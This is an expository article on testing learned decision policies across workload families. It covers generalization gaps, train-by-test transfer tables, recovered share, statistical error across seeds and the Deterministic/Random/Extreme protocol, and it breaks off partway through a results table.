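# Cross-distribution testing of learned decision policies: specialists, generalists and transfer between workloads

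## Training on one workload family and testing on another

Researchers use cross-distribution testing to measure how a learned decision policy trained on one kind of workload performs on another. A policy is a rule that maps what an agent observes to the action it takes, and a learned policy is developed through trial and error instead of written by a programmer. Researchers have trained such policies to control network traffic, scale cloud services, tune compilers, route vehicles, steer robots, play games and carry out tasks through language models. Conditions in use rarely match those in training, and a good training score does not show how a policy will perform when they differ.

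### A server-scaling policy and a traffic spike

Cloud scaling is a convenient small example. A web service runs as several identical copies, called replicas, and the number of replicas has to rise and fall with traffic. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?*, trained policies for this job in a simulator modelled on Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software in the cloud. Every 15 seconds the policy receives six numbers (processor load, memory use, request rate, response time, error rate and the current replica count) and adds or removes up to two replicas, or leaves the count alone. It is penalised 0.01 per replica at each step, and 1 for any step in which responses are too slow or too many of them fail.

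The training traffic wandered at random between 30 and 250 requests a minute. The researchers then ran the policy, without retraining, on other patterns, including a sudden spike from 80 to 240 requests a minute and back. The policy trained with PPO (proximal policy optimization, a common learning algorithm) had no bad steps on flat, cyclical or steadily rising traffic, but averaged 19.1 out of 240 on the spike.

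Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a failure to extrapolate to traffic the policy had not seen in training. That may be right, but the evidence is weak. The same policy averaged 12.6 bad steps on its own training pattern, and the difference of 6.5 on the spike could easily be chance, since the standard deviation across five training runs was 12.8 on the training pattern and 17.8 on the spike. The spike's peak of 240 requests was also within the range the policy had trained on, so if the spike does hurt performance, the likely cause is its suddenness rather than its height.

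### Reinforcement learning, episodes and return

The policy is trained by reinforcement learning, which works through repeated attempts. The policy acts, the environment changes and produces a numerical reward, and the algorithm adjusts the policy to make actions that led to more reward more likely. Each attempt is called an episode, and here it covers an hour of simulated traffic. The total reward in an episode is the return, and a policy's average return is its score.

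The usual formal model is the Markov decision process. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, gives it five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a reward function and a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after each action. Castro also points out that most algorithms maximize a discounted sum, in which a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t for some γ below 1, while researchers on his example benchmark of Atari games report the undiscounted total. The published score therefore differs slightly from the training objective even when the workload stays the same.

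### Contexts and workload families

An ordinary Markov decision process describes a single environment. *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) extends the model to many environments, which testing across workloads requires. It defines a contextual Markov decision process as a tuple (C, S, A, M), where C is a set of contexts, S and A are the states and actions that all contexts share, and M assigns to each context c an ordinary process M(c) with its own transitions, rewards and starting distribution. The environment sets the context at the start of each episode and keeps it fixed until the episode ends. The paper's main example is a website whose visitors behave differently depending on their age, location or device.

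A fixed context can include changes over time. In the server example, the context is the traffic pattern for the whole hour, including the spike, while the request rate at a given moment is part of the state, so the context does not change when the spike arrives. Biedenkapp (2026), in *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning*, objects that static contexts fit the real world badly. For example, a robot that steps off a paved path onto grass encounters new friction mid-episode, and its battery drains at a rate that depends on its actions. An experimenter can often handle the first kind of change by putting a whole schedule into the context, as with the spike. That does not work for the battery, because its schedule would depend on what the robot does and so can't be written in advance.

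A policy can also score poorly across contexts because it cannot observe which context it is in, and further training would not fix that. Biedenkapp gives a toy case with two contexts, 0 and 1, and two actions, 0 and 1, in which the reward is 1 when action and context differ and 0 when they match. If the contexts are equally likely and hidden, every policy averages one half, while a policy for only one of the contexts can earn 1 every time.

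A workload family is a probability distribution over contexts generated in the same way. For example, random-walk traffic between 30 and 250 requests a minute is a family, and each hour of such traffic is a context. Hallak and colleagues avoided assuming a distribution over contexts, but most later work assumes one, including the standard reference on the subject, *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021).

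### The zero-shot transfer problem and the generalization gap

Kirk and colleagues start from a contextual process with contexts C and a distribution p(c) over them. The experimenter chooses a training set C_train and a test set C_test, both subsets of C. Restricting the process to a subset C′ leaves everything else alone and rescales the probabilities, so that

p′(c) = p(c) / Z for c in C′, and 0 otherwise,

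where Z is the sum of p(c) over C′. Write R(π, C′) for the expected return of policy π when contexts come from this restricted distribution. The learner may interact with the training version for a set number of steps and episodes, and has to produce a policy that maximizes

J(π) = R(π, C_test).

In Procgen, OpenAI's suite of computer-generated video games, the learner trains for 25 million steps on 200 levels of a game and is then tested on the full range of levels.

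Two workload families can contain the same contexts in different proportions, such as mostly quiet days in one and mostly busy days in the other. The sets C_train and C_test cannot represent this difference, so they are replaced with two distributions over C. The objective keeps its form.

The generalization gap is the training score minus the test score:

GenGap(π) = R(π, C_train) − R(π, C_test).

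Kirk and colleagues recommend it only alongside the test score itself, since a policy that acts at random has a gap of about zero.

### Fresh samples, shifted versions and different families

New contexts can depart from the training contexts a little or a lot, and a bad score means something different in each case.

The mildest test draws fresh samples from the training family. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) built CoinRun for this purpose, a platform game that generates each level from a random seed. They trained agents on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and scored them on unseen levels from the same generator. Agents overfit substantially with fewer than 4,000 training levels and still noticeably with 16,000. Because both sets of levels come from one distribution, the gap between training and test scores measures how much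 the policy depends on the specific levels used in training.

A shifted test uses the same workload generator as training but changes its settings. *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) uses three versions of each of six control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart. The first version keeps the physical parameters at their defaults, the second draws new values each episode from an interval around the defaults, and the third draws more extreme values from either side of that interval. Training on the second version and testing on new draws from it is interpolation, while training on the second and testing on the third is extrapolation. Shifts can also be very mild. The service controllers in *ARGOS* (2026) trained on a load that cycled through levels of 2, 16, 64 and 4, and were tested on levels of 3, 12, 48 and 6, which rise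 and fall in the same pattern and stay within the training range.

Testing on a different family changes the generator itself, for example from random-walk traffic to a spike, or from an open floor to a maze. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, advises network researchers to hold out whole scenarios, such as link failures and high-load days, as well as random seeds. The line between a shifted version of a family and a different family is partly a matter of convention. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) follows a common practice of using separate sets of contexts for training, interpolation and extrapolation. Those labels can miss a change of family. Every request rate in the traffic spike falls inside the trained range, so anyone who looked only at ranges would call it interpolation.

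### Frozen policies and fine-tuned ones

Zero-shot transfer means performance on a held-out workload, one not used in training or tuning, with no further training on it. Some benchmarks allow training at test time. Cobbe and colleagues contrast their frozen agents with an earlier benchmark based on the game *Sonic the Hedgehog*, which let agents train for a further million steps. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) separates zero-shot transfer from few-shot adaptation, where the agent first gets a few demonstrations from the new environment, and from continual learning, where it trains on several environments in turn and then faces all of them again.

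A score after fine-tuning reflects both what carried over from the old workload and how quickly the policy learns the new one. Both can be worth knowing, but only the zero-shot score isolates what carried over. Kirk and colleagues also prefer it because learning by trial and error on a live system is often unsafe or too slow, and because a policy that needs an expensive audit must be audited again after every update. A frozen policy with memory may still respond to what has happened so far in an episode, and the formal definition permits this.

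### Specialists and generalists

A specialist is a policy trained on a single workload family, called its home workload. A generalist is trained on a mixture of families. In *Beyond Specialization*, Jestel, Bach and colleagues (2026) compared the two in simulated robot navigation. They used four map generators, which produce open floors with scattered obstacles, mazes, irregular corridor networks, and tiled layouts such as warehouses and caverns. They trained four specialists, one on each generator, and one generalist on all four in equal proportion.

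The open-floor specialist reached its goal on 99.5% of new open-floor maps but only 3.3% of mazes, where it drove straight at the goal and hit the walls. The generalist averaged 91.5% on new maps of all four kinds. Its training mixture included all four, so this average does not show how well it would do on a fifth kind.

Whether a policy counts as a specialist or a generalist depends on how the experimenter divides workloads into families. The tiled-layout generator has four presets, for example, and someone who counted each preset as a family would call the specialist trained on that generator a generalist.

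### Why a competent policy can still be narrow

A 99.5% success rate can overstate how well a policy has mastered navigation, partly because a reinforcement learner gathers its own data. Unlike an image classifier, which trains on pictures its developers collected, a policy learns from the situations its own actions lead to. As the policy improves, those actions settle into a few good routes.

Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024) illustrate this failure with a small example in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*. An agent starts at one of the four tips of a cross and has to reach the centre. There are four training contexts, each with its own starting tip and background colour. Once the agent has learned the task, it heads straight for the centre, so its data covers only four situations, in which colour alone predicts the correct move. The correct move actually depends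 on the agent's position, but the data doesn't separate position from colour. PPO mastered all four training contexts but failed on a new colour. The researchers then began each episode with a period of pure exploration, so that the agent also had to reach the centre from other tips against the same colour. Colour no longer predicted the move, and the policy worked on new colours.

Training scores reveal little about how well a policy will do on a different workload. In *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023) trained agents on 40 starting situations in a small four-room grid and varied how long the agents kept exploring. Training scores hardly differed, but the agents that explored longer acted optimally in a larger share of the situations they could have reached and did better from new starting points. They note that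 narrow exploration is sensible when training and testing use the same single environment, because a situation the best policy never enters in training will not come up in the test either.

Cobbe and colleagues wrote in 2018 that it was "customary to use the same environments for both training and testing", and Packer and colleagues criticized the same practice that year. This practice hid overfitting. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that researchers seldom used standard protections against it because those protections bring no visible benefit when the training and test sets are identical.

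Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, found that most evaluations of language-model agents after reinforcement learning still use only the training environment. When they tested agents in other environments, most of the changes were modest gains. But training a 7-billion-parameter model on BabyAI, a grid-world game, raised its score there from 67 to about 89 and cut its score on a simulated shopping site from about 29 to about 10.

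Researchers differ on what to do about narrow policies. Some would train on varied workloads, as with the mixed-map generalist of Jestel and colleagues, expecting that fewer workloads will then be new to the policy. Others would train on the target workload itself, an approach supported by *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), where single-task robot experts slightly outscored multi-task policies on average. Others would change the model or the training environment, as in *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), which links transfer in language-model agents to how much information the environment's states contain and how much planning its tasks require. Some would first compare any learned policy with a fixed rule, because in the server benchmark of Zhang and colleagues, a calibrated rule cost less than every viable learned policy on all six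 traffic patterns.

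## Measuring transfer with a train-by-test table

An experimenter with several workload families can train one specialist on each and test every specialist on all of them. The scores form a train-by-test table, with one row per training family and one column per test family. The entry R(i,j) is the mean return on family j of the policy trained on family i. Home scores lie on the diagonal, and every other cell is a zero-shot transfer score. A row for the base policy (the policy before the training under study) and a row for any generalist are also useful. The base policy's score on family j is B(j).

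The diagonal cells need fresh test contexts as much as the other cells do, because a specialist may have memorised the contexts it trained on. *Gym-V* (2026), a collection of visual environments for training agents, sorts its single-turn environments into six categories and keeps two from each out of training. Even the diagonal scores in its six-by-six table therefore come from environments the model has not trained on.

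### Five environments for language-model agents

Xi and colleagues built a table of this kind for language-model agents. Their environments are WebShop (a simulated shopping site), SearchQA (questions to answer with a search engine), TextCraft (crafting items in a text version of Minecraft), AlfWorld (household chores) and BabyAI (a grid world). They trained the 3-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter versions of the open-weight model Qwen2.5 on each environment separately. They used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several attempts at the same task, here eight, and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

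The test sets ranged from 90 tasks for BabyAI to 400 for SearchQA. Agents attempted each task eight times, and the score is the average on a scale of 0 to 100. The larger model scored as follows.

| Trained on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | AlfWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
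| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| AlfWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

### Raw gap and transfer shortfall

The raw gap, R(i,i) − R(i,j), is a policy's score on the family it was trained on minus its score on another family. It is the generalization gap applied to two families. Random policies are one problem with it. Kirk and colleagues also warn that its size may mean little if training and testing rewards are not comparable, and that a gap of zero can come from an easier test. They still find it useful for distinguishing two methods whose test scores are nearly equal.

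The transfer shortfall compares the visiting policy with the specialist for the test family, R(j,j) − R(i,j). Adding and subtracting R(j,j) in the raw gap connects the two measures:

R(i,i) − R(i,j) = [R(i,i) − R(j,j)] + [R(j,j) − R(i,j)].

The raw gap is therefore the difference between two home scores plus the transfer shortfall. The WebShop specialist has a raw gap of 53.2 points on SearchQA (86.5 − 33.3). Of this, 40.4 points are the difference between the WebShop and SearchQA specialists' home scores, and only 12.8 are shortfall. On WebShop, the SearchQA specialist falls 39.4 points short of the WebShop specialist, but its raw gap is about −1 (46.1 − 47.1), so a reader who saw only the raw gap would think the policy transferred perfectly.

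The difference in home scores reflects how hard the two families are, how well each specialist learned, and how each environment awards points, not transfer. WebShop, for example, gives partial credit, while SearchQA marks each answer right or wrong. Scales can differ considerably even among similar tasks. *One for All* (2026), which tested models across five robot-arm tasks, found that the values in a button-pressing task covered a very different range from those in the other four. Scores should therefore be compared within a column, where every policy faces the same contexts and scoring.

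Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, derived the same identity for language-processing models and measured more than 14,000 shifts between domains, such as from book reviews to airline reviews. Among fine-tuned models, the difference in home scores explained between 27% and 96% of the variation in the raw gap, depending on the task, and between 2% and 60% of the variation in the shortfall. Part of that contrast follows from the definition of the raw gap, which includes the difference in home scores. The more informative result is that a visiting model's score followed the target specialist's score more closely than its own home score on all seven tasks. Calderon and colleagues recommend the shortfall if only one of the two measures is available.

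The two measures differ by R(i,i) − R(j,j) in cell (i,j) and by the opposite amount in cell (j,i), so they have the same average over a complete square table. For the larger model, that average is 38.0 points. The differences don't cancel when a study trains on one easy family and tests on several hard ones, so the raw gap will make transfer look worse than it is.

### Recovered share

Shortfalls in different columns are still hard to compare. The WebShop specialist falls 12.8 points short on SearchQA, against 39.4 for the SearchQA specialist on WebShop, so WebShop training may seem to transfer better. But SearchQA's own specialist improved on the base policy by only 14.9 points, and the visitor missed most of that gain. The recovered share measures how much of the target specialist's gain the visitor achieves:

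recovered share = (R(i,j) − B(j)) / (R(j,j) − B(j)).

By this measure WebShop training recovers 14% of the SearchQA gain, and SearchQA training recovers 32% of the WebShop gain, which reverses the order.

A share of 0 means that the visitor scores the same as the base policy, and 1 means that it matches the specialist. A negative share means that training elsewhere made the visitor worse than the base policy. Changing a column's units or adding a constant to all its scores does not change the share. The shares for the larger model are as follows.

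| Trained on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | AlfWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | – | 14% | 15% | −4% | 56% |
| SearchQA | 32% | – | 3% | −15% | 61% |
| TextCraft | 17% | 7% | – | 8% | 50% |
| AlfWorld | 10% | −11% | 5% | – | 27% |
| BabyAI | −32% | −12% | 12% | 2% | – |

Most of the transfer is to BabyAI. Outside that column, the average share is about 3%, and only SearchQA training tested on WebShop exceeds 17%. Xi and colleagues summarize each row by its average change from the base policy on the four unfamiliar environments. Across all rows, this comes to +3.4 points, which doesn't show how uneven the gains are.

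Transfer is also asymmetric. Training on WebShop recovers 56% of the BabyAI specialist's gain on BabyAI, while training on BabyAI lowers WebShop performance by 32% of the WebShop specialist's gain. Distance between families cannot explain this by itself, because it is the same in both directions. *Gym-V* also reports negative transfer between some of its games, such as from FrozenLake to 2048.

However, the −32% for this pair of environments does not hold across model sizes. In the 3-billion-parameter model, BabyAI training raised the WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4, a recovered share of +18%. Xi and colleagues say the larger model's score dropped because it had come to rely on the lists of valid actions that BabyAI supplies, but the smaller model trained with the same lists and improved.

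Asymmetry in transfer is easy to misread when a study reports only gains. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), which trains small models to negotiate, training on Craigslist-style haggling raised scores in Marketplace, another price-bargaining environment, by 0.317, while training on Marketplace raised Craigslist scores by 0.184. These gains are in different test columns, so they don't establish which direction transfers better without each specialist's score in its own training environment.

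The recovered share becomes unstable when the specialist barely improved on the base policy, because the denominator is then close to zero. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, describe a related problem on the Procgen games. Researchers often divide a new method's score on each game by PPO's score, and a few games then dominate the average. It is safer to print R(i,j), R(j,j) and B(j) beside every share.

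### Easy and hard tasks in one environment

Transfer is much stronger when only the difficulty changes. Xi and colleagues divided each environment's tasks into easy and hard by how well the untrained 7-billion-parameter model did on them, then trained on each group separately. Training that model on easy WebShop tasks raised its score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5. Training on the hard tasks themselves raised it to 81.4, so training on easy tasks achieved 94% of that gain.

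Training on the other difficulty level gave a higher score than training on the tested one in 6 of 20 comparisons, which covered two model sizes, five environments and two difficulty levels. On easy SearchQA tasks, for example, the larger model scored 93.3 after training on hard tasks and 85.8 after training on easy ones.

They also trained on easy tasks and then on hard ones, and report that this order gave the best results in most cases, but it had the best overall score in only 5 of the 10 combinations of model and environment. The alternatives were training on hard tasks alone, easy tasks alone, a mixture, and hard tasks before easy ones.

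### Training on several environments

The same study trained the larger model on one environment and then on another, for all 20 ordered pairs. On the second environment, the final policy beat the specialist in 5 pairs, came within 2 points of it in 5 more, and fell more than 2 points behind in the other 10. The largest gap was 13 points, for AlfWorld followed by BabyAI. Xi and colleagues nonetheless conclude that such training generally matches or exceeds the specialist.

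Performance on the first environment held up fairly well. WebShop scores never fell by more than 1.4 points, while TextCraft scores fell by 3.9 to 9.3 points, depending on which environment came next. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports worse forgetting in language models trained on reasoning problems, whose science scores fell by 12.9 points when training on mathematics followed training on science.

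Xi and colleagues found that scores on environments outside the training sequence largely followed the single-environment pattern. For example, training on BabyAI alone lowers the WebShop score, and adding it as a second stage cut the TextCraft specialist's WebShop score from 38.3 to 23.0. In one exception, training on AlfWorld and then WebShop lowered the BabyAI score from the base policy's 67.0 to 49.7, although training on AlfWorld alone raised it to 72.9 and training on WebShop alone raised it to 79.2. The order of training also mattered. Training on BabyAI and then SearchQA gave a TextCraft score of 40.6, while the reverse order gave 25.0.

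For a generalist, the table records the breadth cost, which is the specialist's score on a family minus the generalist's. The same subtraction works for a policy trained in sequence. After training on WebShop and then TextCraft, the model scored 86.3 on WebShop and 82.5 on TextCraft, so the cost was 0.2 points on WebShop and −1.6 on TextCraft. Xi and colleagues also trained one agent on a random mixture of all five environments. It did well overall, and agents trained on the five in sequence ended at about the same level, though they tried only a few of the 120 possible orders.

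### Why no policy can beat the best specialist

A negative breadth cost, or a visitor that beats the home specialist, can suggest that broad training yields something specialized training never could. A short argument rules this out. Let Π be the set of all policies that a given network can represent with given observations and memory, and let R_j(π) be the expected return of policy π on family j. Define the best achievable score on j as

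V*(j) = max R_j(π) over all π in Π.

Every policy in Π satisfies R_j(π) ≤ V*(j), whatever it trained on. So if a visitor from family i beats the specialist for j,

R(j,j) < R(i,j) ≤ V*(j),

and the specialist's training stopped at least R(i,j) − R(j,j) short of the best policy for its own family. The same holds when a generalist beats the specialist. On easy SearchQA tasks, then, training on easy tasks left the larger model at least 7.5 points below what the same network could achieve, if the measured scores are accurate.

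A specialist can fall short because it stopped exploring too early, overfitted a limited set of training tasks, or trained for too few steps. Its training objective may also differ from the published score, for example if the objective discounts later rewards and the score does not.

The argument also shows that the breadth cost cannot be negative under perfect training. Each specialist can use the best policy for its own family, while a generalist must use one policy for all families, so the generalist can at most tie. Sometimes it must do worse, as in Biedenkapp's example of two hidden contexts that require opposite actions.

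The bound applies only within one class of policies. A generalist with a larger network, a longer memory or an extra observation may beat the best specialist that lacks them. The bound also covers only what a network can represent, not what an algorithm will find. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that training on a plain mixture of reasoning domains matched or beat training on single domains. This is consistent with the bound. Someone with a fixed training budget might reasonably choose the mixture.

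### Optimality gap

If specialists can fall short, the shortfall has a moving reference point. A weak specialist makes every visitor in its column look good. Some problems offer a firmer reference in the form of a strong conventional solver, vehicle routing being the standard case. Researchers there report the optimality gap, the percentage by which the policy's cost exceeds the solver's on the same instances:

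optimality gap = (policy cost − reference cost) / reference cost.

A 105-kilometre route has a gap of 5% if the reference solver's route is 100 kilometres. Because the solver is run on the same instance, the gap adjusts for instances that are longer or harder, which makes gaps in different columns easier to compare.

If the solver finds optimal solutions, the gap can't be negative and measures how far the policy falls short of them. Many solvers give only good approximations, which may get worse on large instances under a time limit. A policy's gap can then shrink from small instances to large ones because the reference got worse. A solver may also use information unavailable to the policy, such as requests that have yet to arrive. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a methods guide, calls such references oracle baselines and treats them as a useful standard that a learner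 may never reach.

Agarwal and colleagues use "optimality gap" differently, to mean the average amount by which normalized scores fall below a chosen target, such as human performance on Atari games. Their measure doesn't use a solver, and scores above the target count the same as scores at the target.

### Training runs and test instances

Every cell of the table is an estimate, and it has more than one source of error. Training again with a new random seed gives a different policy, and drawing new test instances gives a different score for the same policy. With n training runs, each tested once on the same m instances, the variance of a cell's average is roughly

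σ²(runs)/n + σ²(instances)/m + σ²(rest)/(nm),

where the last term covers chance within episodes and the tendency of some runs to do well on particular instances. More test instances do nothing for the first term, and more training runs do nothing for the second.

Researchers often measure only one of these. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that repeated runs on a fixed set of questions do not measure the uncertainty from sampling the questions. The opposite mistake is to test only one trained policy, however thoroughly. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained models with two reward objectives, three seeds each, and measured how far their behaviour depended on their stated reasoning. Each run's result was statistically significant by itself, but the three estimates for one objective were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. The runs differed from one another by more than the two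 objectives did.

The number of training runs needed depends on how much their results vary. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, calculates that confirming a 5-point gain takes 16 seeds per method and confirming a 2-point gain takes about 100. Halving the effect quadruples the number of runs needed. These figures imply a standard deviation of about 5 points between seeds, assuming the usual 5% false-alarm rate and 80% chance of detecting a real effect.

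In some set-ups, scores vary much less between runs. *MLToolBench* (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to do machine-learning work, using two methods with three seeds each, and found standard deviations of 1 point or less on both familiar and held-out tasks. The better method led by 5 points on held-out tasks, and three seeds were enough to establish that lead because the scores varied so little. But three runs give only a rough estimate of the variation. If scores are normally distributed, a measured standard deviation of 1 from three runs is compatible with a true value from 0.5 to about 6.

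A small number of training runs can also miss rare failures. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* describes a small navigation problem on which DQN, a standard algorithm, fails badly in about 5% of runs. An experimenter who trains ten times has a 60% chance of seeing no failures, and will then overestimate the average performance and underestimate its spread. According to the guide, five runs are almost always insufficient for strong claims, and even 30 can be too few.

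### Pairing

When two policies are tested on the same instances, comparing them instance by instance reduces the variance of their average difference by 2Cov/m, where Cov is the covariance of their scores across instances and m is the number of instances (Miller, 2024, *Adding Error Bars to Evals*). Much of the noise cancels if both policies tend to score poorly on the same instances. Wang calculates the effect for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Two models that each solve about half the problems must differ by 11 points for an unpaired comparison to be significant. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers reduces it to between 2 and 4.

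Because a shortfall compares different policies in one column, the experimenter can pair results by test instance. For a raw gap, which compares the same policies in two columns, it is natural to pair them by training run. In the server-scaling test of Zhang and colleagues, for example, the same five trained policies produced both the home average and the spike average. The averages differ by 6.5 bad steps, with a standard error of 9.8 if we treat them as independent. Using the five policies' individual differences might well give a smaller standard error.

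In simulators, using one random seed for everything can break the pairing between runs. Networks of different sizes draw different numbers of random values during initialisation, so their episodes then start in different states. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* recommends separate seeds for the agent and the environment.

Test instances also need to be independent, or the analysis has to account for their grouping. Miller found that the correct standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, was three times the naive one. Episodes that share a map or a website raise the same problem.

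### Interval estimates

Agarwal and colleagues showed how much small samples distort published results. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then repeatedly drew small sets of those runs, treating each set as a separate study. Median scores varied so much that studies of the usual size, three to ten runs, could rank the algorithms wrongly. On Procgen, where researchers had claimed successive improvements, several of the supposedly better methods had only a 50–70% chance of beating the older method on a randomly chosen game.

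They recommend reporting intervals computed by a stratified bootstrap. The analyst draws runs at random with replacement, separately for each task, recalculates the overall score, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results forms the interval. The bootstrap worked well with ten runs per task, but with three the intervals were too narrow. The analyst can also compute an interval for a recovered share by redrawing both training runs and test instances and recalculating the whole fraction each time. When two methods' intervals overlap, the analyst should compute an interval for the difference between them, since overlap alone does not show that the methods are equal.

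Agarwal and colleagues also recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarters of the scores and averages the rest, and needs fewer runs to give a stable estimate. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* objects to using it within a single environment, where the discarded scores may be the catastrophic failures that matter most. The objection seems right for a transfer table, which should show when a policy usually performs adequately on a workload it wasn't trained on but occasionally fails badly. The guide suggests tolerance intervals instead, which estimate the range that contains a chosen share of trained policies, such as 90%. Unlike confidence intervals, they do not shrink to zero width as runs are added.

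A large table can also produce false alarms. With 20 off-diagonal cells and a 5% threshold, an average of one cell will look significant even if training elsewhere has no effect. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. For 20 cells, the threshold becomes 0.25%, which corresponds to a change of about three standard errors.

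The 7-billion-parameter results of Xi and colleagues can be checked this way, at least for noise from the choice of test tasks. For scores between 0 and 1 with mean p, the standard error over m tasks is at most √(p(1−p)/m). Using that upper limit and ignoring pairing, only 2 of the 20 changes from the base policy pass: the 18.5-point gain on WebShop from SearchQA training and the 18.3-point loss on WebShop from BabyAI training. The test is deliberately strict, and more changes would probably pass if the individual task scores were used. It leaves out variation between training runs, which can't be estimated from the published table because each cell has only one score.

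## Choosing held-out workloads and making the comparison fair

A train-by-test table measures transfer only to the test families in its columns. A scaling policy may handle busier traffic but fail on burstier traffic, so an experimenter who tests only one of these could draw the wrong conclusion about transfer in general. The first step in choosing test families is therefore to list the ways a workload can change.

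### Factors that can change

In the server-scaling example, the arrival pattern can change from steady to bursty, and the size of the problem can grow with the number of requests. The dynamics change if new replicas take longer to start, and the observations change if response times reach the policy late. The goal changes if the operator penalises slow responses more heavily.

Kirk and colleagues use a similar list (starting state, dynamics, observations and reward) and found that benchmarks vary some of these more often than others. Of the 55 environments they surveyed, 42 varied the state and 29 the observations, but only 20 varied the reward and 19 the dynamics. They attribute this to convenience, since rearranging objects or changing colours is easier than building an adjustable physics engine. When the goal changes, the policy often has to observe the new goal for the test to be solvable.

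If several factors change at once, you can't tell from a low score which one caused it. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* shows the value of changing them separately. The researchers trained a robot model to pick up household objects, first with one object in a growing number of scenes, then with a growing number of objects, each in a single scene. Training on more scenes improved success in new scenes but hardly raised success on new objects above the base policy's level. Training on more objects improved both. A single test that mixed new scenes with new objects would have hidden this difference.

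The next tests combine changes, because a policy may handle two changes separately but fail when they occur together. In an example from Kirk and colleagues, training varies friction between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, or varies gravity over the same range while friction stays at 1. A test with both at 0.5 uses only familiar values, but the policy never trained on that combination. They call this combinatorial interpolation. A test can also interpolate on one factor and extrapolate on another, as *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out, so each factor needs its own label.

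None of this is possible if the experimenter controls only a random seed. In a generator such as Procgen's, one seed sets the layout, enemies and colours together, so the only real choice is how many levels to train on. Kirk and colleagues recommend generators that randomise small details and leave the main factors adjustable.

### Tests inside, at the edge of and outside the trained range

For each factor, some tests should fall inside the trained range, some at its edge and some outside it. If peak traffic in training runs from 100 to 200 requests a minute, an experimenter might test peaks of 150, 200, 250 and 300. Two or more points outside the range help show whether performance declines gradually or collapses.

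The edges of the training ranges deserve more attention as the number of factors grows. If training draws three factors independently and uniformly, only 0.8% of training contexts will have all three in the top or bottom tenth of their ranges (0.2³ = 0.008). A test in one of those corners counts as interpolation, even though training included almost no contexts there.

Kirk and colleagues roughly rank held-out conditions by expected difficulty. The easiest are new values between trained ones for a factor with a natural order, such as friction. New combinations that involve an unordered factor, such as a game mode, are harder. Values beyond the trained range are harder still, and a game mode that never appeared in training is the hardest.

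### The Deterministic, Random and Extreme protocol

Packer and colleagues turned these ideas into a fixed protocol in 2018. In their pendulum task, the Deterministic version keeps the pendulum's length and mass at their default of 1. The Random version draws each from 0.75 to 1.25, so its contexts fill a square around the default. The Extreme version draws each from either 0.5 to 0.75 or 1.25 to 1.5, so its contexts fill four smaller squares that touch the corners of the Random one. With d parameters, the Extreme version has 2^d boxes instead of four squares.

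Neither the Random nor the Extreme version includes contexts that mix extreme and ordinary parameter values. Every Extreme test therefore moves all the parameters out of range together, so a failure can't be traced to any one of them.

The researchers varied two or three physical parameters in each of six tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), driving a car up a hill (MountainCar), swinging up a two-link pendulum (Acrobot), holding a single pendulum upright (Pendulum) and making two simulated robots walk (HalfCheetah and Hopper). They measured success rates, such as how often a robot walked 20 metres, because a heavier robot can earn a different reward for the same walk.

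The researchers compared four algorithms. A2C and PPO are standard methods with no special mechanism for generalization. EPOpt trains mainly on the episodes with the lowest returns, here the worst 10%, to make the policy robust. RL² gives the policy a memory that lasts for two episodes, so it can learn about its environment in the first and use that knowledge in the second. EPOpt and RL² both need an underlying algorithm, so they ran each with A2C and with PPO.

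The researchers trained each policy for 15,000 episodes and tested it on 1,000, for all nine pairs of training and test versions. They summarised the results in three numbers. Default is the score for training and testing on Deterministic, and interpolation is the score for training and testing on Random. Extrapolation is the geometric mean of the scores for Deterministic to Random, Deterministic to Extreme, and Random to Extreme. The success rates below are averages over the six tasks, with a recurrent network for RL² and a feed-forward network for the rest.

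| Algorithm | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78.1 | 76.6 | 63.7 |
| PPO | 78.2 | 70.6 | 48.4 |
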